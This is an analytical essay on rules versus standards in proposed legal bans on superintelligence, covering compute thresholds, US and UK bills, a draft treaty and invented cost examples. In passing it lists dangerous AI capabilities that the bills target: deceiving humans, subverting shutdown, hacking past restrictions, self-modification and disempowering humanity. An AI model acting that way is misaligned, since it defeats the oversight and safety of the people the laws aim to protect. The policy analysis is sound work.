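# Rules versus standards in a ban on superintelligence

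## Rules, standards and the thing to be banned

A legislature that wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could write "no training run above 10^26 operations", which caps the computation used to train a single AI model. It could also write "no one may develop AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains". Engineers plan the size of a training run in advance, so a company can tell whether its next project is lawful under the cap before training starts. Under the general wording, it has to guess how a court or an agency will interpret "exceeds", "human abilities" and "most domains".

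Both sentences have counterparts in real law and politics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives 10^26 as the threshold in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 United States order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The general wording is close to how ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

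Lawyers call the numerical cap a rule and the general prohibition a standard. Usage of both words varies a good deal, so this section uses the definition from the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, which suits a comparison of costs and incentives. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or agency applies general words to what somebody did. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

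The difference between rules and standards is one of degree, since a law can list some substances and add criteria for the rest. Kaplow also points out that the wording matters less than what people understand in advance. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, a bare ban on "hazardous substances" works almost like a rule that incorporates the study. The same could happen with AI if a statute forbade AI that "exceeds human abilities across most domains" and every developer expected the courts to defer to a government institute's published test results. Developers would plan around those results, and the standard would in effect be a rule.

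A rule can also be partly a standard, if the statute leaves open how to apply it. With a cap of 10^26 operations, for example, a court may have to decide whether the count includes abandoned runs, later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or the arithmetic used to generate artificial training data. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to measure operations for various types of systems.

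### Timing, precision and complexity

Arguments about rules and standards often conflate when a law's content is decided with how precise its words are and how complex its command is. Kaplow uses "precision" for the amount of detail in a law and treats detail as a main source of complexity. For a ban on AI, it helps to distinguish precision from complexity. Precision, in a narrower sense than Kaplow's, is how clearly the words separate lawful cases from unlawful ones. Complexity is how many distinctions the command draws. "No training run above 10^26 operations" is precise and about as simple as a law can be. A statute with twenty categories of AI system, each subject to "appropriate" limits, would be complex and imprecise.

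Rules can be simple or complex. A single speed limit for every road in a country is a rule, and so is most of a tax code, because people can find out what the law requires before they drive or file. A ban on superintelligence could consist of one cap, or of a long schedule with separate caps for language models and biological models, an exemption for medical research and a method for adding up successive training runs. Both versions would be rules in Kaplow's sense.

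Standards can become precise through precedent, which Kaplow describes as a conversion, perhaps only partial, of a standard into a rule. Bodansky (2003), in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, cites railway crossings as a common illustration of the distinction between the two. The law of negligence asks people to take reasonable care. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), which arose from the death of a driver at a crossing, Justice Holmes of the US Supreme Court made that duty much more definite by holding that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Cardozo returned to reasonable caution, since at some crossings leaving the vehicle is useless or even dangerous. The Court made both changes without needing Congress to amend a statute.

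Kaplow disputes another common assumption, that standards are subtle and rules crude. A judge who applies a standard may consider everything, but standards would be subtler in practice only if courts spent practically unlimited effort on each case, and they don't. Tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax or precaution was appropriate. A court deciding whether a system "exceeds human abilities across most domains" might hear months of expert evidence. It might also settle on two or three well-known test scores, and its decision would then be cruder than a carefully drafted schedule of thresholds.

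### Proxies, compute and capability tests

Legislators who cap the number of operations used to train an AI system care about what the system might do, and they use the count as a measurable proxy for that danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* presents such thresholds as compromises between the concept that deserves scrutiny and the things that regulators can measure. It adds that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides the scale at one point. A model just under the threshold is therefore hardly safer than one just over it.

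Training compute is the most common proxy in AI law. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total doesn't depend on speed, so a slow computer that runs for long enough reaches the same number as a fast one. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred million billion billion operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, one twenty-fifth as much.

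The European Union's AI Act explicitly uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and it attaches extra duties to such models, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. Because the Act does not forbid models above the threshold, an error in that number means some extra paperwork for a European developer. The same error in a ban would end the whole project or let through the system that the ban exists to stop.

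A law is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless acts and under-inclusive when it permits harmful ones. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be over-inclusive if it stopped a very large model that could only forecast weather. It would be under-inclusive if a developer reached dangerous capabilities with half the permitted compute, which is a realistic possibility. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* lists better data, optimisation of models and new architectures as ways to raise capability without more compute. Whether a law has either fault depends on its purpose. If the cap were meant to save electricity, stopping the weather model would not be a mistake.

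General wording has the same problem. A standard that bans "AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains" still uses ability as a proxy for danger, even though the usual argument for standards is that they let a court consider the danger directly. Read literally, the phrase covers a broadly capable system that is entirely under control, and it leaves out a narrow system that is superb at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else.

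The main alternative to compute is a capability test, which scores what a system can do, whatever went into building it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the leading developers have built their own safety frameworks around capability thresholds, which trigger stronger security and deployment controls, while regulators have used compute as a proxy. Either measure can be used in a rule or a standard. For example, "No system that scores above 90 per cent on the following test" limits capability and is a rule, because its content is complete before anyone acts. A developer can calculate compute from a plan, before building anything, but a capability test needs a system to test. If a ban on *developing* something relies on a test alone, it therefore applies only once much of the development has happened.

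### What is unusual about this prohibition

An agency that lists hazardous substances can measure their toxicity and study past spills, but nobody has an agreed specimen of superintelligence to examine. Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* describes it as a hypothetical level of AI with no standard technical benchmark. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that some people in the industry have begun to use the word for AI that already exists. According to Business Today, the Trump administration wants "super intelligence" to "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, but has not yet said what the new term means. A statute that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would leave its scope open to dispute, and on one reading it would ban the chatbots that people use every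 day.

Even people who agree that superintelligence lies in the future disagree about how they would recognise it. Business Today quotes the definition given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to establish the modern concept. He describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains". People could dispute how large a lead counts as "greatly", and whether the system must beat the average person, the best specialist or large organisations of specialists. A court would also have to decide how to count domains, since mathematics could be one of them or forty. These choices matter because AI systems have uneven abilities. A system might outdo every living programmer and still fail at tasks that a competent office manager finds easy. Whether it exceeded humans across "virtually all domains" would then depend on which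 domains were on the list.

The harm may also be irreversible. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence with goals contrary to human interests could permanently disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction. They grant that experts differ, and cite aggregated opinion in which many put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Even if that figure is wrong, the possibility creates a legal difficulty, because courts give a standard its content by deciding cases after people have acted. That works for railway crossings because the courts are still there after the accident and later drivers can learn from the judgment. If the first serious violation of a superintelligence ban caused the catastrophe, no court would be able to explain what the statute had meant.

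This does not rule standards out, because someone can also apply a standard before the act. Kaplow notes that with licences and injunctions it may not matter whether the law's content is fixed early or late, since a definitive decision is made before the conduct takes place. An agency could judge each large project against the words "exceeds human abilities across most domains" before the developer begins. It would then have to predict from a plan what the finished system could do, and nobody can do this reliably. Scher and colleagues, who work in the field, write that no one knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. This makes it just as hard to choose the number in a rule.

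### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for a ban reached a wide public in October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition should end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will go about the work "safely and controllably". The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories in an early report. A later copy of the institute's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

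The object of the prohibition is worded as a standard. The sentence does not define superintelligence, and the accompanying texts define it in different ways. A note above the Statement describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets a lower bar by requiring only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and omits "significantly". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the object as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system that narrowly beat every human at 70 per cent of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the note's, and probably not Bloomberg's.

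Both conditions for lifting the ban are standards too. "Broad scientific consensus" leaves open whose opinion counts, how many may dissent and what level of safety counts as "safely". "Strong public buy-in" leaves open which public must agree and how to measure its support. With the Statement, the institute released an American poll in which 64 per cent of respondents wanted nobody to build superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the Statement does not make polls the test. A drafter could turn either condition into a rule, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote of a named scientific academy and a majority in a referendum.

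The loose wording was probably an advantage for a petition. Hardin lists Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the initial signatories, and they seem unlikely to have agreed on a limit in floating-point operations. Signatories could even disagree about whether they were asking for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

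A law must settle questions that a petition can leave open, or appoint someone to settle them later. Scher and colleagues turned the Statement's demand into a draft treaty built around a cap on training compute, which replaces much of the standard with a rule. Four effects help determine whether that replacement is worthwhile. The first is the cost of compliance, meaning what developers and officials spend on finding out what the law allows. The second is how much activity the law deters, since a developer who cannot locate the boundary may abandon harmless work to avoid crossing it. The third is gaming, which counts against a rule because a developer who knows exactly where the boundary lies can build right up to it or arrange a project to fall technically outside it. The fourth is adaptation. Engineers may find ways of building AI that a number chosen in 2026 does not capture, and a standard's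 general words can cover them only if a court or agency is willing to read those words broadly.

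## How the proposed bans draw the line

Four texts from 2025 and 2026 show how drafters have handled the choice between rules and standards so far. One is the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Two are bills to ban superintelligence outright: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which Sanders and Casar introduced in the United States Congress in September 2026, and the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament the same year. The fourth, S. 2938 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme for very large models rather than ban superintelligence. It is useful for comparison because it contains both a compute threshold and a verbal definition of superintelligence, and uses them for different purposes.

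### Two definitions in three weeks

The sponsors of S. 5493 changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Both versions are standards, but they cover different systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, carried in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance and capabilities "across most domains".

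The largest change is that the wording of 23 September drops the word "match". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) distinguishes superintelligence from "artificial general intelligence", a theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. A system that performed as well as people at everything and better at nothing would be superintelligence under the wording of 3 September but not under that of 23 September, so a company could then build it lawfully unless another part of the bill prevented it.

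The required breadth also changed, from "a broad range" to "most". If a court worked from a list of a hundred domains, "most" would mean at least 51. "A broad range" has no fixed minimum, and a court could reasonably find that thirty were enough if they were as different as law, chemistry and music. A system that beat people in forty domains would therefore probably be forbidden under the earlier wording but permitted under the later one. The earlier wording also let a prosecutor count "tasks", which are smaller and much more numerous than domains. The later wording is a little more precise because "most" is a fraction that someone could calculate, but the result depends on the list of domains.

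The later release omits the words "can easily be modified to exhibit". A model that falls short of the human mark but would pass it after a weekend of fine-tuning is already superintelligence under the earlier wording, but not under the later wording until someone does the fine-tuning. "Easily" is another standard, because it could refer to money, time or expertise, and a change that is easy for a leading laboratory may be impossible for a university.

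A press release condenses a bill, so the absence of this phrase does not show that the sponsors deleted it from their plan. The release also omits "plan and execute" from its description of dangerous systems, though the Los Angeles Times included those words in its account of the bill the same day. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" is better supported, since the newspaper also uses "exceeds".

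A system can also count as superintelligence without any comparison to humans, if it is capable enough to bring about the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way to do this. The release adds the destruction of humanity and drops "undermining". Dropping that word narrows the test, because a system that floods an election with forgeries might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it. Even the narrower version counts overthrowing one government as disempowering humanity, so the bill could cover a system that helped a small group seize power in Washington but posed little danger to the rest of the world.

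The disempowerment test addresses the harm that worries the sponsors more directly than any count of domains does. It would also cover a narrow AI that designs pathogens, which a test of general ability misses, if those pathogens could destroy humanity. But a court could not ask for a demonstration, and no developer can safely run one, so courts and developers would have to infer the capability from milder tests and debate among experts. This test is therefore the least rule-like part of the bill, though its purpose is the easiest to understand.

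### Precursor characteristics

The bill also forbids systems that fall short of superintelligence if they have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Reason, is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Three more, reported by Roll Call, are giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Subverting shutdown commands may be the sixth, since the sponsors name it among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the government would supervise.

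A list makes a standard more definite, but how much more depends on whether the list is exhaustive. If only the six characteristics count, a developer has six questions to answer. If they are examples, "could lead to" remains a catch-all clause, a general prohibition that covers what the list misses. That clause would be very wide, because better memory, longer attention to a single task and cheaper computer chips could all lead to superintelligence in the ordinary sense of "could".

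The listed items are also general. Whether a chatbot gives "uplift" to a weapons designer depends on what the designer could have found in a library and whether the baseline is a novice or an expert. "Greatly accelerate" leaves the starting speed and the size of the increase undefined. A drafter could turn the first characteristic into a rule by defining both, for instance by forbidding any system that lets a specified team finish a specified set of research tasks in half the usual time. "Automate" is also open to interpretation because AI research consists of many activities. A court would have to decide whether a system that writes and runs experiments automates the research when people still choose the questions.

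The precursor list largely cancels the change in the main definition. A system that matched humans across a broad range of domains would no longer count as superintelligence, but it would probably match them at AI research too. It could then automate that research, which is enough to make it unlawful. It could probably also deceive people, since people can. The change of wording clearly frees only systems that equal humans in many fields and have none of the six listed characteristics, and it is hard to think of a realistic example. The precursor list therefore sets the boundary that matters to a company planning its next model. Casar presented the bill in much the same way, saying in the Orlando Advocate's copy of the release that it would "immediately halt" capabilities such as AI that develops new AI in place of humans.

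The British bill, as its drafters describe it, treats precursors less severely. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes three aims: to prohibit developing superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom, to "monitor and restrict" its precursors, and to have the country begin leading negotiations for an international agreement. Monitoring precursors only makes sense if some may lawfully exist. Under S. 5493, by contrast, a precursor's legality depends only on whether it has one of the characteristics, however closely it is supervised.

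The difference affects how much harm a mistake in the definition would do. If a law only requires companies to register and submit to inspection when they build a precursor, a definition that is too wide leads to unnecessary inspections, whereas in a criminal ban it stops the work. The British approach therefore gives drafters more room to describe precursors in general words, though they must still say which body does the monitoring and what it may restrict. British statutes often leave such details to regulations made by ministers, which can specify what a general phrase covers before anyone acts on it.

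### The pause and the permits that follow

S. 5493 would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the affected systems as advanced ones that meet "certain technical requirements". If those requirements are quantities such as training compute, the pause, unlike the permanent ban, has a rule for what it covers. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

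The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until certain conditions are met. This keeps it from ending if the department opens without rules ready, but a president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by failing to staff it, and one who disliked the pause could end it early with minimal rules. Still, these conditions are much easier to verify than the scientific consensus and public support that would end the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

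After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before deploying the system publicly. A board of scientific advisers would help the department write its requirements. Tom's Guide reports that officials could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Kaplow noted that licences of this kind make timing less important. The department can use broad criteria, and a developer still gets a definite answer about its own project before spending the money.

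The bill is only partly a licensing law, because its bans on superintelligence and on precursor characteristics are permanent and apply alongside the permit system. A company might get a development plan approved and then find that the trained model was unexpectedly good at hacking. The model would be illegal even though the plan was lawful. If approval also protected developers from prosecution for characteristics that neither they nor the department had predicted, they would have much more certainty, but the ban would be weaker when a system turned out to be more capable than anyone expected.

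### Limits written as numbers

Scher and colleagues define most of their treaty's limits numerically. States that joined would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to an international technical body before starting, and could carry out smaller runs without its oversight. Training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would take about four times the 10^24 limit. The treaty would therefore stop companies from repeating training runs they have already done, which makes it much stricter than a ban on some hypothetical future machine. Most existing AI services would remain available.

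The treaty also limits chips, because a cap on operations is of little use if nobody can see the computers that perform them. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that many data centres use, would have to sit in a facility that inspectors monitor. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a hidden cluster of sixteen would need about two years at full speed to reach the training cap of 10^24 operations.

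Scher and colleagues' treaty would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It needs a provision like this because a better training method could let developers build a dangerous system without exceeding the cap. But nobody can measure how far a paper advances a field the way they can count operations. A method for training models on half the data might be a step toward superintelligence, a way to make hospital software cheaper, or both. Somebody has to classify research as it appears, so this part of the treaty is a standard unless officials publish detailed lists of forbidden topics. The draft is still closer to a rule than S. 5493 is, but its cap depends on the research standard to remain effective.

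S. 2938 is closer to a pure rule, at least for the companies that must obey it. According to CongressDocket's section-by-section summary, the bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a hundred times the treaty's cap. Counting integer operations as well covers developers who train with whole-number arithmetic. Developers above the threshold must take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and give the department code, training data and model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) when it asks. Unless they comply, they may not deploy the system.

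The bill also defines artificial superintelligence in words. CongressDocket lists three elements: long-term autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance across domains, and the potential for self-modification to circumvent human control. If a system needs all three, this definition is narrower in one respect than the one in S. 5493, since it would exclude a system that outperformed every human but could work only in short sessions under supervision. The definition raises much the same problems of interpretation as "most domains", but they matter less here because it sets what the programme studies and no company's duties depend on it. Developers use the number to determine whether they must participate, so officials can take their time debating what superintelligence means and can use test results when they do.

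The programme would have to start within 90 days of enactment and include adversarial tests, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave using techniques as sophisticated as real attackers use. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, with yearly updates. The bill's text on Congress.wiki also calls for options up to "potential nationalization" in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. In effect, Hawley and Blumenthal would have Congress collect evidence before it decided what to forbid. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, welcomed this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. It praised the requirement to disclose almost everything about a system before deployment because this would give the government a much better view of what companies are building.

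The two texts also differ in how their thresholds can change. Under S. 2938, the Secretary may propose a different definition of an advanced system, which takes effect only if Congress approves it. This keeps an elected body in control of the threshold, but the procedure is slow and Congress may do nothing. The treaty would let its technical body revise the thresholds, which is faster but gives governments less say over limits that could close down part of their industry. The programme in S. 2938 also ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, whereas the ban in S. 5493 is permanent.

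### Forbidden acts, state of mind and punishment

Where the line falls also depends on which acts are prohibited. The sponsors' summaries of S. 5493 mention developing and deploying superintelligence, and Tom's Guide adds acquiring and distributing it. For systems with a precursor characteristic, Reason lists developing, possessing, funding and deploying, and deployment includes use inside the company that built the system. Internal use is important because a laboratory could use an unreleased model to design its successor without ever offering the model to customers. S. 2938 would not prevent this, because its prohibition applies only once a system is deployed, which it defines as releasing the system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody.

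A ban on possession, unlike a ban on training, could put a company in violation without the company doing anything new. Suppose a company has held a model for a year when an outside researcher discovers that it can help design a pathogen. The model now appears to be forbidden. A cap on training compute would avoid this problem, because the number of operations used to train a finished model is fixed.

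The required state of mind helps with part of this problem. S. 5493 punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The company in the example would not be reckless before the discovery if it had no reason to suspect the capability. But a manager could be reckless if he went ahead after his evaluation team warned that the next model would probably automate most of the company's research, even if he hoped the team was wrong. If the law covered only intentional violations, the prosecutor would have to prove much more about what the manager wanted.

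A recklessness requirement gives less protection to a developer who knows the facts but misjudges the law. A developer may have measured exactly how much a model speeds up research and honestly believe that the increase is not "great". Courts do not ordinarily excuse a defendant for misreading a statute, so the developer bears the risk that a jury disagrees. Under a numerical cap, the developer could still make a calculation error, but would rarely have to predict how other people would interpret a word like "great".

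These uncertainties matter more because the penalties are severe. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, this applies to certain decision-makers in companies and to people acting on their own. Companies face what the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. The government could also confiscate intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties also apply to anyone who attempts to "circumvent" the prohibitions, which is itself a standard because it can cover conduct that complies with the letter of the law.

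S. 2938, which uses a 10^26 threshold, sets a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The treaty binds states, which would then have to set penalties in their own law. Of these drafts, S. 5493 has both the severest punishment and the vaguest boundary. That combination is understandable if one believes that a single violation could be catastrophic, since this would be a reason both to deter strongly and to avoid leaving gaps. But it leaves S. 5493 relying on general wording where criminal law usually requires precision.

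### Prospects in late 2026

None of the four proposals is law. S. 5493 was still in committee in November 2026, and S. 2938 had got no further as a separate bill. However, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office describes a programme of the same name in section 9 of a broader AI bill. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of S. 5493 and S. 2938 will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. *Bernie Sanders unveils how he’ll push for Medicare for All* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November, that Sanders expects to chair the Senate health committee, and that he plans to push for "sweeping limits" on AI. President Trump can still veto a ban, and he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

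Casar has meanwhile suggested a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November he called for a "skinny bill" against it and thought that some Republicans might support one. According to Reason, when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the first precursor characteristic, which includes the phrase "automate or greatly accelerate".

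A bill on this one subject would avoid the argument about how many domains make a superintelligence. But it would depend entirely on deciding how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement, while the larger bill can also rely on other tests. Reason cites an estimate that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the day before Casar's post. METR found that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A skinny bill would need to settle whether a doubling is enough to count as self-improvement. It could set a numerical limit, such as a maximum speed-up or a minimum share of decisions made by people, but it would then also have to specify how to measure this inside a private laboratory.

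Sobel introduced the British bill as a private member's bill, meaning it came from an individual legislator and not from the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. The treaty remains a proposal by researchers, who acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

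The table orders the four texts roughly from most rule-like to most standard-like. A dash marks a point that ControlAI's short public description of the British bill does not cover.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Measure | Who fills in the content | Penalty | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Deploying a very large model without taking part in federal testing | More than 10^26 training operations | Congress, in advance | At least $1 million a day | The Secretary of Energy proposes a new definition and Congress approves it |
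| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters, research toward superintelligence | 10^24 FLOP for training, 10^23 for further training, sixteen H100s for clusters; general words for research | The treaty for the numbers; officials for research | Left to each state's law | The treaty's technical body revises the thresholds |
| S. 5493 (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor characteristic, and advanced development during the pause | Comparison with humans, capacity to disempower humanity, six characteristics | Courts and a new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution and forfeiture for companies | Congress amends the definition, courts interpret it, and the department writes the requirements for permits |
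| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Sobel, drafted by ControlAI) | Developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom; restricts precursors | General words in ControlAI's description | — | — | Parliament amends the law |

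## The cost of settling the law before or after people act

For a ban on superintelligence to work, someone has to find out which AI projects are dangerous enough to forbid. Under a rule, the legislature or its advisers do this research before the law takes effect. Under a standard, each company does some of this research when it plans a project, and a court or agency does more if the project leads to a case. Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) gave an early economic account of the choice between rules and standards. Kaplow makes several of the same main points and compares the costs of writing the law, learning what it requires and applying it in a case.

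A rule takes more work to write than a standard. Officials who want to list hazardous substances must first study which ones are hazardous and in what quantities, while a ban on "hazardous substances" lets them postpone that research. Similarly, a legislature that caps training compute needs some idea of how danger grows with compute, but it could forbid AI that "exceeds human abilities across most domains" without any research.

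Complying with a rule and enforcing it both cost less because the research already exists. A company checks the list or the number, and so does the judge. Under a standard, the company has to study its own project and then predict how a court would judge the results, and the court may have to hear experts on the same questions.

The extra cost of writing a rule arises once, but the savings recur whenever somebody acts. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be better for frequent conduct, and standards for conduct so varied that any particular situation is rare. For example, many small dry cleaners use similar fluids and could not work out the environmental effects themselves, so the government should specify in advance how to dispose of the fluids. Researching a chemical that hardly anyone uses might never help anybody. The number of reported cases is a poor guide to how frequent conduct is,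 because thousands of people may comply cheaply with a clear rule without a single lawsuit.

### An invented example

Suppose that a rule costs 20 to write, 0.1 per actor in legal advice and 1 for each case that a court or agency decides. A standard costs 2 to write, 1 per actor in advice and 5 per case. Under either, 2 per cent of actors end up before a court or agency. The figures are invented and share one arbitrary unit.

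Each additional actor then adds 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.12 under the rule and 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.1 under the standard. For *n* actors the totals are:

- Rule: 20 + 0.12*n*
- Standard: 2 + 1.1*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same when 0.98*n* = 18, or when *n* is a little over 18. With 5 developers the standard is much cheaper, at 7.5 against 20.6, because almost all of the rule's cost is research that few people use. With 5,000 actors the rule costs 620 and the standard 5,502. Advice accounts for 5,000 of the standard's cost and decided cases for 500, so most of that cost would never appear in court records.

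The result depends heavily on the cost of writing the rule, which could be high for a compute cap because nobody yet knows what scale of training is dangerous. If finding out cost 2,000 instead of 20, the rule would be cheaper than a standard only with more than about 2,040 actors. A legislature can avoid this cost by picking a number without doing the research, but the number may be badly wrong.

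### Who has to ask

*n* is the number of people who must ask whether the law applies to them, which can be far larger than the number to whom it does apply. A standard may therefore not be the cheaper choice, even though only a handful of companies could plausibly try to build superintelligence in the next few years.

For example, under the precursor list in S. 5493, a university group that builds tools for running experiments would have to ask whether its tools "greatly accelerate" AI research. A small company selling software that looks for security flaws would want legal advice about the item on hacking. So would its investors and the customers who run the software on their own machines, since the bill also covers funding and possession. After paying for advice, most of these people would probably learn that they had nothing to fear.

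Under a standard, only people close enough to the boundary to be unsure pay for legal advice. The owner of a chess program knows without a lawyer that it does not exceed humans across most domains. But general words such as "could lead to" superintelligence leave many people unsure.

Under the treaty's cap of 10^24 operations, nearly all of them could work out in minutes whether a training run is lawful. A single H100 chip would take about thirty years of continuous work to reach that total, so a university group that has rented four of them for a month can be certain that its run is lawful. Some of the same people would still have to pay for legal advice, because the treaty's separate restriction on research is a standard.

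One company may also need legal advice many times. Even with only five developers, *n* is 50 after one year if each starts ten projects and every project raises a new question. The rule then costs 26 and the standard 57. Advice on the tenth project might cost less than advice on the first, particularly if the projects are alike. But Kaplow's argument for standards depends on the projects being different, and the largest AI projects may well be, since each tends to use methods the previous one did not.

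### Deciding whether to ask

The example so far assumes that everyone pays for advice. Kaplow observes that people buy it only when it is worth the price, and that those who don't either give up the activity or go ahead without knowing whether it is lawful.

Whether a developer abandons a project, goes ahead without advice or pays for advice depends on the project's value, as another example with invented numbers shows. The developer thinks there is an even chance that the project is unlawful. Punishment would be certain and would cost 100, and an expert could settle the question for 10. Abandoning the project gains nothing. Going ahead without advice yields the project's value minus an expected punishment of 50. A developer who pays for advice proceeds only if the answer is favourable, so the expected gain is half the project's value minus 10.

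Advice is therefore the best choice for projects worth between 20 and 80. Developers abandon less valuable projects, including the half that would have been lawful. Developers with projects worth more than 80 go ahead without advice, and half of them break the law. If advice costs 1 instead of 10, developers seek it for all projects worth between 2 and 98, and if it costs 25 or more, they don't seek it at all.

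This is why a rule can change what people do as well as what they spend. When it costs less to find out what the law requires, more people find out and act accordingly. Kaplow adds that this can hold even if courts applying a standard would draw finer distinctions than the rule does, because a distinction affects conduct only if people can predict it. A court might draw a line between research tools and automated researchers, but that won't help a company that had to choose two years earlier.

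If companies expect the government to catch violations, the penalties in S. 5493 should lead most of them to get legal advice before they act, since dissolution would cost a company more than most projects are worth. But a developer who puts the chance of detection at one in ten treats a punishment of 100 as if it were 10, and may see no reason to pay for advice.

### Where the numbers come from

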